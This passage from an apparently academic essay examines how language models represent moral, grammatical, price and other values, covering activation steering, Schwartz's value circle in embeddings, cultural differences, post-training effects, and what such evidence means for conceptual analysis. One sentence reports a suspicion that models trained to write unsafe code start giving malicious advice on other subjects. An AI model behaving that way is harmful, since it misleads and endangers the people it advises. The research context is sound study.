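| Model | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and retail prices | Price ratings and the model's own moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
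| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that morality affects grammar ratings in most open models, whose weights anyone can download, but not in closed ones, and that it affects price ratings in some models of both kinds. But in their full results, morality strongly affects grammar ratings in GPT-3.5, which is closed, and has almost no effect on grammar or price ratings in GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5, which are open. Size doesn't explain the differences either, since the number of parameters was almost unrelated to the amount of overlap. Reasoning may be a better explanation, because some of the unaffected models, including GPT-OSS, reason before they answer.

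The activations show a similar asymmetry. In Qwen2.5 7B, sentences' projections onto the moral and grammatical directions correlated at up to 0.75. In the layer where the correlation peaked, wrongdoing lowered a sentence's position on the grammatical direction, but grammatical errors did not affect its position on the moral one. The results for price are harder to interpret. The moral and economic projections correlated at 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one. Taken at face value, the middle layer represents objects near a crime as more expensive, yet the model rates them as cheaper. Overlap in a single layer therefore does not reliably predict how the model will answer.

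Outsiders can't examine the activations of closed models, so the team used separate OpenAI and Google models that turn texts into vectors. In OpenAI's, projections onto the grammatical direction correlated at 0.68 with people's moral ratings. The team suspects that closed models have the same overlap internally and correct it before they answer. But the same projections correlated at only 0.14 with people's grammar ratings, so the direction may not have represented grammar.

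Base models have the overlap too, so it doesn't come only from post-training. But post-training can change it drastically. In some layers of Mistral Small, the correlation differed by more than 1 between the base and post-trained versions, so it must have been positive in one and negative in the other.

To test whether moral information interferes with the other ratings, the team changed the activations along the moral direction while the model answered. For an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, the new activation is

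$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Ordinary ablation sets $\alpha$ to 1, which makes the projection zero. This had no reliable effect on moral ratings, so the team set $\alpha$ to 2, which reverses the projection. In the invented model from the first section, the white lie's projection would change from 3.4 to −3.4. In Qwen2.5 7B, this "double ablation" raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the layer where it worked best. (The 0.20 baseline is lower than in the table, perhaps because these tests used a smaller sample of answers.) Grammar ratings also became more accurate, but ratings of things like animal size did not change.

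### The same overlap, judged by two standards

Kozlowski and Boutyline treat overlap between value directions as a sign that models resemble people, and *Value Entanglement* treats it as a sign that they don't. The two results are compatible, because the correlation between two ratings depends on the items being rated as well as on the raters' concepts. Height and weight are different things that correlate among adults, but you could easily choose a group of adults in which they don't.

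In ordinary words, different kinds of value usually occur together. Peace is both good and pleasant, and fraud is neither, so people's ratings on different scales overlap. Cho and colleagues wrote sentences in which something is good in one way but not in another. The same person could give ratings that overlap for the words but differ for the sentences without changing any concepts.

A model that rated everything on a single good–bad scale could also do well on the words, but it would do badly on the sentences. Suppose people's ratings of words for goodness and for beauty correlate at 0.7. A model that matched their goodness ratings perfectly, without a separate notion of beauty, would still correlate at 0.7 with their beauty ratings. The high correlations in Kozlowski and Boutyline's study therefore don't show that the Llama models distinguish between these kinds of value. Sentences in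 which the values conflict are a better test, for the same reason that researchers should test a moral probe on unpleasant good deeds.

The studies also asked people for different kinds of judgment. Whether winter is kind has no correct answer, so people can only report what they associate with winter. For grammar, people had instructions to consider the number of errors, so if a sentence felt wrong because it described a crime, they could discount that feeling and check the verbs.

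An auditor can therefore compare a model with two human standards, people's associations and their considered ratings. The auditor should usually prefer considered ratings, because people stand by them when they reflect. A model that values a house for a bank should not lower its estimate because the owner once stole medicine, even if a person in a hurry would. Psychologists have found that people often let one good or bad quality affect their judgement of other qualities, but most people would regard this halo effect as a mistake once they noticed it.

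Conceptual analysis has traditionally relied on considered judgements. Associations are more useful to someone who wants to know how people form first impressions, or why advertisers photograph cars in front of mountains. They may also be the only standard for questions like whether winter is kind, where there is nothing to work out. If researchers don't say which standard they are using, they could report the same overlap as a success or a failure.

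### Why a crime might make a sentence look ungrammatical

Most of the models in *Value Entanglement* must have had people's distinction between kinds of good available, even if their immediate answers didn't fully respect it. Gemma 3 27B's grammar ratings correlated at 0.80 with people's, so it can clearly tell good grammar from bad. When the team asked models to reason step by step before rating, the effect disappeared in all 11 models that had shown a significant effect on grammar, and in 15 of the 19 that had shown one on price. The simplest explanation of the results, that some models lack the distinction, is therefore hard to believe of most of them.

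The explanation is more plausible for price in the smallest models. Gemma 3 4B's price ratings correlated at 0.89 with its moral ratings and at only 0.03 with real prices, and reasoning barely helped. The model may have little information about what watches and clocks cost, and may instead rate whether the scene sounds good. A lack of price information is hard to separate from moral influence here, because morality and price are uncorrelated in these sentences, so the squares of a model's two correlations can't add up to more than 1. A correlation of 0.89 with morality limits the correlation with price to about 0.46, even if the model has accurate price information.

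Another possibility is that models have absorbed associations from human writing that people also have but suppress when they rate things carefully. Writers use "good" and "bad" for deeds, meals and sentences, and representing these uses together may help a model predict their words. Liga and colleagues' result fits this explanation well, since adding a single direction shifted models' verdicts on morals, manners, taste and evidence. The effect of step-by-step reasoning also fits, since such reasoning could correct a model's initial judgment, much as people correct their first impressions.

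If models associate all good things with one another, pleasant scenes should have some of the same effects as good deeds. The team tested this with morally neutral scenes, such as sinking into a hot bath or finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. Pleasantness significantly affected grammar ratings in only one of the 11 models. It affected price ratings in eight of the 19, and in Qwen2.5 7B, price ratings correlated with pleasantness at 0.85 and with morality at 0.73. In some models, then, price seems to be associated with goodness fairly generally, while the effect on grammar is more specific to morality.

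The sentences and questions may also have produced part of the effect. The price scale ran from near zero to over a million dollars. If a model divided it evenly, a 25-dollar watch would score almost exactly −10 and a 39,500-dollar watch about −9.2, leaving little room for price to affect the score. The prompt also referred to "the purchasable good involved in the scenario", which could easily mean the medicine when someone sells counterfeit cancer medicine next to a wall clock. When the prompt defined economic value as a market price, independent of moral associations, only five of the 19 models showed a significant effect, which suggests that some had misinterpreted the original question. But because the definition also excluded moral associations, it may instead have helped the models suppress them.

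This explanation works less well for grammar. Defining grammaticality still left a significant effect in six of the 11 models, and giving examples of ratings strengthened the effect in nearly all of them. Crimes and errors are both unusual in text, so the team also checked whether models just give low ratings to improbable sentences. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was still 0.40 in a set where sentences with more errors were no less probable than the rest.

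The double ablation is harder to interpret. If good deeds raised price ratings only through the moral direction, reversing the projection would make good deeds lower the ratings by the same amount, and the ratings would be no more accurate. They became more accurate, so moral information probably reaches the price ratings by other routes too. For example, if a good deed raised a rating by one point through this direction and by one point through others, ordinary ablation would leave an error of one point, while reversal would leave none because the two effects would cancel out. The improvement is still evidence that moral information interferes with price ratings, but the team may have offset that information without removing it.

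Absorbed associations probably best explain the grammar results, while unclear questions and ignorance of prices may explain much of the price results. But the case for absorbed associations depends on a claim about people that these studies did not test.

### Rating sentences in a hurry

The claim is that people's first impressions of grammar also depend on morality. The table gives the correlations between moral and grammar ratings for people and for the 11 models with a significant effect.

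| | Immediate ratings | Ratings with time to reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not measured | 0.05 |
| Models | 0.29 to 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.16 |

To fill the gap, researchers could let people read each sentence at their own pace and then give them two seconds to rate its grammar. A second group would have no time limit. If the models have absorbed human associations, the hurried group's ratings should also depend on morality, perhaps about as much as the models' immediate ratings do. If people don't have these associations, the hurried group would misjudge grammar more often than the other group but would rate sentences about crimes no more harshly than sentences about kindness.

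The group giving hurried ratings would need more raters, because hurried ratings are less consistent, which would pull every correlation towards zero and could hide a real effect. The experiment would also need more actions than the original 17. Even if we treat the 68 sentences as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the human correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.19 to 0.28, so people's considered ratings could be slightly correlated too.

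The researchers should also ask people about prices, both when they have to answer quickly and when they have time to think. Even after some thought, people might value a clock less if it had stood next to a crime. In that case, retail prices would be the wrong standard for how people value things, though still the right one for a model that advises a shop.

If hurried people turned out to resemble the models, a model's immediate ratings could be useful evidence about human associations, and its ratings after reasoning could be better evidence about considered concepts. An auditor would still want the overlap fixed. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap also helps explain why models trained to write unsafe code start giving malicious advice on other subjects. If many kinds of value share a direction, training that changes one could change the others, but they have not yet tested this.

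### Is there one concept of good?

People and models both appear to place very different things on one scale of goodness. This evaluation dimension is about equally likely whether Moore or Geach is right, so it gives little reason to prefer either view. Geach says that people who want a knife, a horse or a thief normally choose one they think good. This general link with choosing could produce a shared dimension even if good knives and good thieves had no property in common. The dimension could also arise because good things often occur together, or because we use the same word for them.

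People's ability to separate morality from grammar doesn't settle the matter either. It fits Geach's point that a good tennis stroke need not be a good act, but Moore's followers could accept it too. Geach says they agree that "good" varies in ordinary use and claim only that it names a single property in statements like "pleasure is good". None of the 136 sentences contains a statement of that kind.

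Price and grammar are also odd examples of goodness. An expensive watch can be bad, and so can a grammatical sentence if it is dull or confusing. The kinds of goodness that von Wright distinguishes would make a better test. Geach points out that we can call someone a good burglar without commending them, so people and models could rate both the skill and the morality of a burglar who opens a safe in ten seconds. They could also rate how pleasant a bitter medicine is and how much good it does.

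If Wiggins is right about the central case, people's considered ratings of medical and instrumental goodness should depend on whether a thing helps some being to fare well. Researchers could test this by, for example, describing the same drug as saving a patient or as prolonging the patient's pain, and seeing which ratings change. They might use a model to choose which cases to try, but only people's answers would show whether Wiggins's idea describes their concept.

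## Maps of human values, and whose values they show

When people argue about what to do, they usually appeal to specific values, such as freedom, tradition or success, rather than to goodness in general. These values can conflict even if everyone agrees that all of them are good. Psychologists have mapped how people's values relate to one another, and researchers can compare a model with such a map in more detail than with a single scale from good to bad.

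### Schwartz's circle

The most widely used map comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad goals that guide people's lives. The 1992 version sorts 57 values, such as "wealth", "equality" and "obedience", into ten types arranged in a circle. Achievement is next to power, because both serve a person's own interests, and opposite benevolence, which serves other people's. Self-direction is opposite conformity. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that researchers can divide the circle as finely as they like because it is continuous. A later version has 19 types.

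The circle comes from people's ratings of how much each value matters to them. Researchers calculate how strongly the ratings of each pair of values correlate across people. An algorithm called multidimensional scaling then places the values on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together and negatively correlated ones far apart.

Some people give high ratings to everything, which would make all the values correlate positively. Researchers therefore usually subtract each person's average rating before calculating correlations, as *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) does. Someone who rates freedom 6, success 5 and obedience 4 then gets 1, 0 and −1, and so does someone who rates them 4, 3 and 2. The two people have the same priorities and differ only in how they use the scale.

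The map shows which priorities go together but not how much each one matters to people, so two countries could produce the same circle even if people in one cared far more about tradition.

### Ranking values and conceiving them

How people rank values can differ from how they think of them. A doctor may care a great deal about both success and helping others and still see them as very different. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, point out that importance ratings don't measure what values mean to people. They therefore asked participants in the UK and Brazil how similar the values were.

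In one study, 109 students rated the similarity of every pair among 16 values. The resulting map had a fit of 0.86 with Schwartz's, where 1 is a perfect match after rotating, flipping and resizing one map to fit the other. The fit depended on the task, and was only 0.49 when 129 people sorted all 57 values into piles. Their map mostly separated social values from personal ones, with tradition and concern for others at one end and personal success and excitement at the other.

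In the last study, 152 people arranged the 57 values on a screen by similarity and also rated their importance. The fit between the map made from the arrangements and the map made from the ratings was 0.74. Individually, 59 per cent of the participants produced an arrangement that matched Schwartz's better than chance. An earlier study by Pakizeh and colleagues found a much weaker connection, with a correlation of −0.26 between how similar people judged two values to be and how differently they rated their importance. How people rank values seems to be related to how they conceive of them, but a map of one is not a reliable substitute for a map of the other.

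Text is more likely to reveal how people think about values than how their priorities correlate, because writers compare values, give examples of them and argue about what they require. To recover the correlations behind Schwartz's circle, a model would have to learn which priorities occur together in the same person, but its training text mixes documents by different people.

Language models retain some information about how values correlate across people. Rozen and colleagues gave six models Schwartz's questionnaire 300 times with each of several prompts. With plain instructions, the answers did not show human-like correlations between values. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person who cares about something specific, such as "obeying all rules and laws", the correlations came much closer to those found in 53,472 people. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values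 in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered models along one of the two axes on which the World Values Survey compares countries. The models also moved along the other axis, in line with the correlation between the two in human data. The models could have learned these patterns from what people wrote about their own priorities, or from what others wrote about people like them, in which case the patterns might be stereotypes.

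### Questionnaire items as vectors

In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2026) tried to recover Schwartz's circle of values without collecting human ratings. They computed an embedding, one vector for a whole piece of text, for each of the 57 items in Schwartz's revised questionnaire, such as "It is important to her to form her views independently". They then averaged the three vectors for each of the 19 values and correlated every pair of averages.

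Across the 171 pairs, these correlations had a correlation of 0.74 with those in ratings from 49 countries, so the embeddings explained 55 per cent of the variance in the human figures. (This figure compares pairs of values, so it is not comparable with the 0.74 that Coelho and colleagues found between two maps.) The result is for the best of five embedding models. When Pellert and colleagues compared each model's map with the human map along its two axes, the best model scored 0.88 and 0.82, while the others scored between 0.26 and 0.78.

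This method has trouble with opposed values because unprocessed embeddings rarely correlate negatively. All 57 items are sentences about what matters to somebody, and their vectors reflect this and everything else they share. Directions inside a model can have the same problem. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that the directions for security and self-direction were similar, although Schwartz's theory treats the two values as opposed.

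Pellert and colleagues' solution is to subtract the average of all the items from each one:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_i = \mathbf{y}_i - \frac{1}{57}\sum_{k=1}^{57}\mathbf{y}_k$$

Suppose there were only four items, each with a vector of two numbers: obeying rules (9, 3), keeping traditions (9, 1), forming your own views (9, −3) and seeking adventure (9, −1). The cosine similarity between obeying rules and forming your own views is 0.8. The average of the four vectors is (9, 0). Subtracting it from the vectors for obeying rules and forming your own views leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), whose cosine similarity is −1.

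Subtracting the average vector works, but it would produce negative correlations in any set of items. The vectors then add up to zero, so each must point away from at least one other. If two of the four sentences had been about apples and two about pears, apples could have ended up opposite pears, even though they don't conflict. The same is true of the human ratings once researchers subtract each person's average, which is the same operation if you treat each position in the vector as a respondent. The evidence that a model represents conflict between values is therefore that the correlations are lowest for roughly the right pairs, not that some are negative.

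### Values or wording?

The embeddings might reflect how Schwartz's team worded the questionnaire more than how people think about values. For example, the three items about nature presumably all mention nature, and their embeddings are more consistent with one another than people's ratings of them are (0.92 against 0.83 on a standard measure). Wording may also affect the ratings, since people tend to give similar answers to similar sentences, so some of the 55 per cent could come from the effect of wording on both the embeddings and the ratings.

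The models' training data may also have included the questionnaire, or articles explaining which values Schwartz thinks are opposed. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they gave the models no information about the study's purpose. But if a model learned during training that self-direction and conformity are opposites, its vectors would reflect this whatever the prompt contained.

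Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, avoided the questionnaire's wording by using mostly arguments that people had labelled with the values expressed. For each of 20 values, they took 200 questions, each with one answer expressing the value and one neutral answer, and found a direction from the difference between the two sets of answers. They then subtracted the average of all 20 directions and compared the similarities between directions with those on a perfect circle, where neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart.

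In a base model with 9 billion parameters, the rank correlation with the circle was 0.46, or 0.51 when the team built the directions from a sparse autoencoder's features. The pattern survived when they paraphrased every question and answer. However, many arguments were labelled with several values, so neighbouring values may have had similar directions partly because they shared arguments. When the team favoured arguments with a single label, the correlations fell but were still significant.

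Another group of methods steered the model towards a chosen value about as well, but their directions did not correlate significantly with the circle. A direction can therefore make a model favour tradition without capturing how tradition relates to obedience or freedom.

Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the questionnaire's wording explains everything. But the models may have learned the structure from discussions of Schwartz's theory, which are common in text, rather than from ordinary writing about values. Researchers could write new descriptions of the values that avoid the theory's vocabulary, ask people to judge how similar the descriptions are, and compare the embeddings with both these judgements and importance ratings. The most informative pairs would be those where the two human measures disagree. If the embeddings matched the similarity judgements on these pairs,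 that would be good evidence that the embeddings reflect how people conceive of values.

### One scale for well-being

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) looked for a single value, well-being, in a model's vectors. They used the utilitarianism section of ETHICS, a large set of moral test questions. Utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise well-being, and the section consists of pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. In one pair, a person eats an apple that looks sweet but turns out to be sour, or makes the same mistake with a laundry detergent capsule. Paid workers wrote and ranked the scenarios from the point of view of a typical person from the US. Other workers ranked them again, and the dataset's creators removed those that caused substantial disagreement.

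Freire and colleagues computed an embedding for each scenario and found the first principal component, the line along which the embeddings varied most. They used the human rankings only to learn which end of the line was pleasant and where to set the threshold. Using this component alone, they could identify the more pleasant scenario 73.9 per cent of the time with an OpenAI embedding model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BERT-large had scored 74.6 per cent after training on all the labelled examples. With 300 components, the best accuracy was 81.8 per cent. These are old models, and GPT-4 had already reached 88 per cent through prompting alone.

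The first component depends on which texts researchers choose. These scenarios were written to differ in pleasantness, so it is less surprising that their embeddings differed mainly in pleasantness. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the scenarios is a kind of supervision. BERT's moral line had the same weakness, since it largely disappeared when Schramowski and colleagues drew the verbs at random.

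When the team first posted the result online, a critic objected that the test captures only what a very crude hedonist would prefer, and so has little to do with what people value. The team replied that they were testing empirically whether models can represent even this much, and that larger models generally did better. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a model could get better at predicting pleasantness without learning anything else about well-being.

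To answer the critic, researchers would need cases in which the more pleasant option is worse for the person. A painful vaccination could be better for someone than an afternoon on the sofa, and finishing a hard degree better than years of comfortable boredom. If the component ranked these options by pleasantness, "well-being" would be the wrong name for it. People would disagree about some of these cases, and the dataset's creators deliberately left out cases of that kind.

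### Differences between languages and cultures

The ETHICS labels record what paid workers thought a typical American would find pleasant. Researchers who translate such labels carry that standard into other languages. In *Exploring Multilingual Human Value Concepts in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) looked for directions for seven concepts, including fairness, harmfulness and deontology (the ethics of duty), in 16 languages and three families of models. They found usable directions in every language the models had been trained on. In a Llama 2 model, which had learned mostly from English, the English directions differed from the others. In a BLOOMZ model, the outliers were the languages with the least training text, such as Tamil and Swahili.

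This pattern follows the amount of text in each language, although it could be mistaken for a difference between cultures. The test sentences could not have shown a cultural difference, because the team machine-translated them from English and kept the labels from the English originals. A high score in Tamil shows that the model can apply those labels to Tamil sentences, even if Tamil speakers would have labelled them differently. The team left cultural differences to later work.

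More recent studies have had mixed results on whether models express different values in different languages. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) tested 12 Chinese social values with 86,400 dilemmas in six languages. A model could answer the same dilemma differently in different languages, but a direction found in one language could steer it in another. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) prompted models in English and Chinese, scored them on standard dimensions of national culture, and found few significant differences. This may mean that the models express much the same values in both languages, or that the test was not sensitive enough to detect the differences.

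Neither result shows whether a model's answers match those of the people who speak the language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) comes closer to testing this, using dilemmas that people had judged independently in each language. The relationship between moral values and the models' judgements varied by language and only occasionally matched the one in native speakers' data. Translation cannot explain the mismatch, because the human judgements were not translated.

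Schwartz's theoretical circle doesn't fit people perfectly either. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* confirms the circle overall, except for the position of one value. In the theory, being dependable is next to caring for others. Among the Chinese participants, it was on the opposite side, between the values of personal success and those of order and tradition. This agrees with the results of the 49-country study, so it may not be peculiar to China. A model that perfectly matched the theoretical circle, which Abootorabi and colleagues used as their standard, would put dependability in the wrong place.

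### Averages that match nobody

Even within one country and language, people have different concepts of the same things. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning. They also report that people wrongly assume others share their own variant.

As in the example of dignity, an average of several concepts need not be anyone's. Suppose half of the people who label a set of pay decisions think a bonus is fair if it reflects hours worked, and half think it is fair if everyone gets the same. Each group's labels give a different direction in a model's activations, and a projection above zero counts as fair:

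| How to split the bonus | First group's direction | Second group's direction | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hours worked | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Equally | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The average direction classifies both splits as fair, although each person in the example thinks one of them is unfair.

The model may still represent "fair" differently in a post by a trade unionist and a post by a factory owner, and the average may appear only when a researcher fits one direction to everybody's labels. Researchers can check by fitting a separate direction for each group and testing whether it predicts that group's new verdicts better than the shared direction does. Human ratings can hide the same differences. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement about research on abstract concepts, criticizes studies of word meaning for averaging them away and assuming that what young adults say is true of everyone.

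### What post-training does to diversity

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether language models reproduce the diversity of people's concepts. They asked questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" and used the answers to estimate the probability that a population has more than one concept of a finch. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. The models' figures were mostly well below these, even when prompts assigned them different ages, jobs and home towns, and the models did not show more diversity for politicians than for animals, as people did. Models with post-training based on human or AI preferences generally showed less diversity than closely related models without it.

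The simulated people disagreed at least as often as real people do, but they seldom split into consistent groups, such as one that classed finches by size and another that classed them by biology. A researcher who measured only how much the answers varied could mistake this noise for diversity. The models were small (7 billion parameters) and are now old.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a related effect in newer models. They collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability each model assigned to those responses. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16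 in Qwen3.5. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality and other details barely improved their predictions.

This seems to conflict with Studdiford and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning predicts a more human-like structure. But that finding may only reflect base models' trouble with answering questions. Binz and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring probabilities.

Most of these experiments were not about values, but Abootorabi and colleagues found that instruction tuning also weakened the match with Schwartz's circle, from 0.51 to 0.33. Where possible, it is therefore better to use a base model to learn about the people who wrote the training text. Post-training doesn't have to make a model less like people, though. Centaur, which researchers trained further on human responses, became better at predicting people even in new experiments. The weaker match probably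 comes from training models to give correct or helpful answers, which often differ from the answers people give.

### Contested concepts

Disagreement about fairness may be part of the concept, not just a difficulty in measuring it. The philosopher W.B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are essentially contested, meaning that using them properly involves endless dispute about their proper use. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. Such concepts express approval of something complex, and people can reasonably disagree about which of its parts matter most. For example, one person might call a country democratic because citizens can vote out the government, while another thinks equality between citizens matters more.

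In Gallie's account, each side in a dispute over a concept knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Both sides also trace the concept back to an example they respect, such as a democratic tradition that each claims to be continuing. They are therefore not simply talking about different things, as they would be if one meant a river bank and the other a savings bank. Gallie thought their competition could even help keep alive what was good about the example.

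If fairness is like this, neither an average direction nor a separate direction for each group captures the dispute. Separate directions would make it look as if the unionist and the factory owner had unrelated concepts that share a name. A better description would include the cases on which they disagree, the reasons they give each other, and the cases both accept, such as the unfairness of a referee who takes a bribe. Text could be a particularly good source for this because people write so much when they disagree.

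A measure of diversity cannot identify contested concepts by itself. People have different concepts of a finch without noticing, and would probably not argue if they found out. A long argument doesn't show that a concept is contested in Gallie's sense either, since the parties may be confused or may disagree only about the facts. Researchers could test for this by telling people the other side's verdict and reasons, then asking whether the other side is mistaken or using the word in another sense. If the concept is contested in Gallie's sense, people should mostly answer "mistaken", even after both sides have agreed on the facts.

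### Evidence about a named population

To show that a model reveals how a particular population thinks about fairness, researchers need text from that population, judgements from its members, and a second population for comparison. *One Model, Many Morals* had separate human samples but did not train a separate model on each group's writing, so it could not test whether that writing reflects the group's values. Labels written by another model, as in BACH-V, would not identify a population.

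Suppose researchers collect posts from a forum for business owners and another for trade union members, both in English. They train the same base model further on each forum, using equal amounts of text, to get two models. People from each group then write some of the test cases, and separate samples from each group judge whether they are fair. The correlations between the models' fairness projections and people's judgements might be:

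| | Owners' judgements | Union members' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on owners' posts | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Model trained on union members' posts | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The 0.60 alone would be weak evidence about owners in particular, because a model trained on union members' posts reaches 0.55. More importantly, each model matches its own group better than the other group, by 0.60 − 0.50 and 0.65 − 0.55, for a combined advantage of 0.20. That total would not change if one model were better at everything, or if one group's judgements were easier to predict. As a control, the researchers could shuffle the posts between the forums and train two more models, whose combined advantage should be close to zero.

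They would also have to survey owners and union members who never post on forums. If the models matched only the people who post, the result would apply only to forum users. Starting from a shared base model also brings in the concepts of everyone who wrote its original training text, which could hide real differences between the groups. Training each model from scratch would avoid this, but few groups have written enough text, and even Quine's two million words were too few.

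## What model evidence can do for conceptual analysis

If the forum experiment succeeds, a model trained on owners' posts will predict which pay decisions owners call fair. A philosopher could accept this result and still ask what it has to do with fairness. Premise 5, that facts about word use bear on the analysis of concepts, is more plausible for some kinds of analysis than for others.

### Three projects

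Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, uses the word "tardy" to distinguish several kinds of analysis. A school district counts pupils as tardy if they arrive after the 8:25 bell. But her son Isaac's teacher hands in the attendance sheet late on Wednesdays, so pupils in that classroom can arrive well after the bell that day without being tardy.

One project is to describe the concept people have by finding out what they would call tardy in various cases. Frank Jackson defends this kind of analysis. Another is to collect clear cases of tardiness and investigate what they have in common, whatever people believe about them, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Philosophers can also ask whether schools should have such a category, and which definition would best serve its legitimate purposes. Haslanger calls this project ameliorative, and it is a form of what many philosophers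 now call conceptual engineering.

A model should be most useful for describing the concept people have. If the first four premises hold, its projections predict people's judgements on far more cases than a philosopher could try on students. But Haslanger also distinguishes the manifest concept, which people state openly, from the operative concept, which guides what they do. The district's rule is in handbooks and letters to parents, but what Isaac knows about Wednesdays is probably written down only in Haslanger's article. A model may learn what people say about fair pay better than it learns the standard they follow when they set wages.

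Model evidence is less useful for finding out what a word refers to. Haslanger holds that, in that project, intuitions about when a concept applies are secondary to what the cases actually share. A philosopher could use a model to find clear cases of unfairness from courts, families and workplaces, and so avoid starting from too narrow a sample. But someone would still have to study the cases, which might share something that no speaker of the language expected.

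In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, Rudolph, Shech and Tamir (2024) list three tasks for conceptual engineering: finding out what the present concept is, deciding what would be better, and getting people to adopt it. They think models can help with the first by exposing biased associations. About 85 per cent of nurses in the United States are women, so a model that linked "nurse" with female pronouns 95 per cent of the time would overstate the association. But the exaggeration may come from the model's training rather than from the people who wrote the text. In one set of images, cooking was 33 per cent more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on the images raised the disparity to 68 per cent. Even an accurate association might be worth changing if it leads people to mistake male nurses for doctors, but no measurement can settle whether to change it.

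In *Intuitions about cases as evidence (for how we should think)*, Andow (2020) argues that intuitions can help with the second task as well. When we feel that a case shouldn't count as fair, we may be expressing a wish for a concept that excludes it. A model could show which distinctions people already draw, and some of these probably exist for good reasons. The philosopher would still have to work out those reasons.

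### Typicality and conditions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains that when an analysis defines a concept by necessary and sufficient conditions, those conditions must hold in all possible worlds, not only for actual things. Language models instead provide graded scores and associations. Rudolph and colleagues imagine a model that continues a sentence about the colour of apples with "red" 70 per cent of the time, "green" 25 per cent and "yellow" 5 per cent. These percentages describe what apples are typically like, but a green apple is just as much an apple as a red one.

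Setting a cut-off on a model's scores doesn't always give a correct condition for falling under a concept. Suppose a robin scores 0.9 on a model's bird direction, a bat 0.5 and a penguin 0.4. Any cut-off low enough to include the penguin also includes the bat. Similarly, a deserved fine could score lower on a fairness direction than an undeserved bonus if people mostly use "fair" for things they welcome. Rudolph and colleagues avoid this problem by treating models' outputs as evidence only about prototypes. They leave open whether a definition determines what falls under the concept.

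The gap may lie in the models themselves and not just in how researchers measure them. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably do so purely by association. Even then, the models' scores could help someone looking for the conditions under which a concept applies. If a machine sorts coins by weight, you can still look at the piles and work out which coins the mint gives the same value.

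Many philosophers would reply that strict conditions for fairness may not exist. Wittgenstein argued that games have only overlapping resemblances, like members of a family, though Bernard Suits later defended a definition of them. If fairness is like games, the best account of it is a list of considerations with rough weights, and a model's scores are closer to what the philosopher needs. Counterexamples would then matter much less, because a fair but unequal division refutes the claim that fairness is equality, but not the claim that equality usually makes a division fairer. If fairness does have strict conditions, the scores are mainly useful for choosing which cases to test.

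Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, propose that a concept is a core without parts, linked to a prototype and to other structures. On one version, the core determines what the concept refers to and the prototype explains quick judgements. A model could then describe the prototype of fairness very well and reveal nothing about what the concept refers to.

Experiments can help show whether a consideration is necessary for fairness or only carries some weight. If it is necessary, removing it should make people deny that a division is fair, however strong the other considerations in favor of the division are. If it only carries some weight, removing it should make people less inclined to call the division fair, but other considerations should be able to compensate.

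### What people call fair and what is fair

A moral realist thinks facts about fairness don't depend on anyone's opinion. If nearly everyone in a society says it is fair to bar women from owning property, nearly everyone is wrong, and a model trained on that society's writing will reproduce the mistake. The realist can still use such a model to find out what people are talking about when they call something fair, because a word that nobody applied to trials, contests or ways of dividing things would hardly be a word for fairness. Widespread agreement may also be evidence that a view is true, as it is when witnesses agree without having copied one another.

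Constructivists think that facts about fairness depend on us, but usually on what we would accept under suitable conditions rather than what we say now. In John Rawls's version, fair principles are those that people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Current usage matters more under constructivism because people's present judgements are a starting point. But a model of those judgements omits the step from what people accept to what they would accept if they were impartial or better informed.

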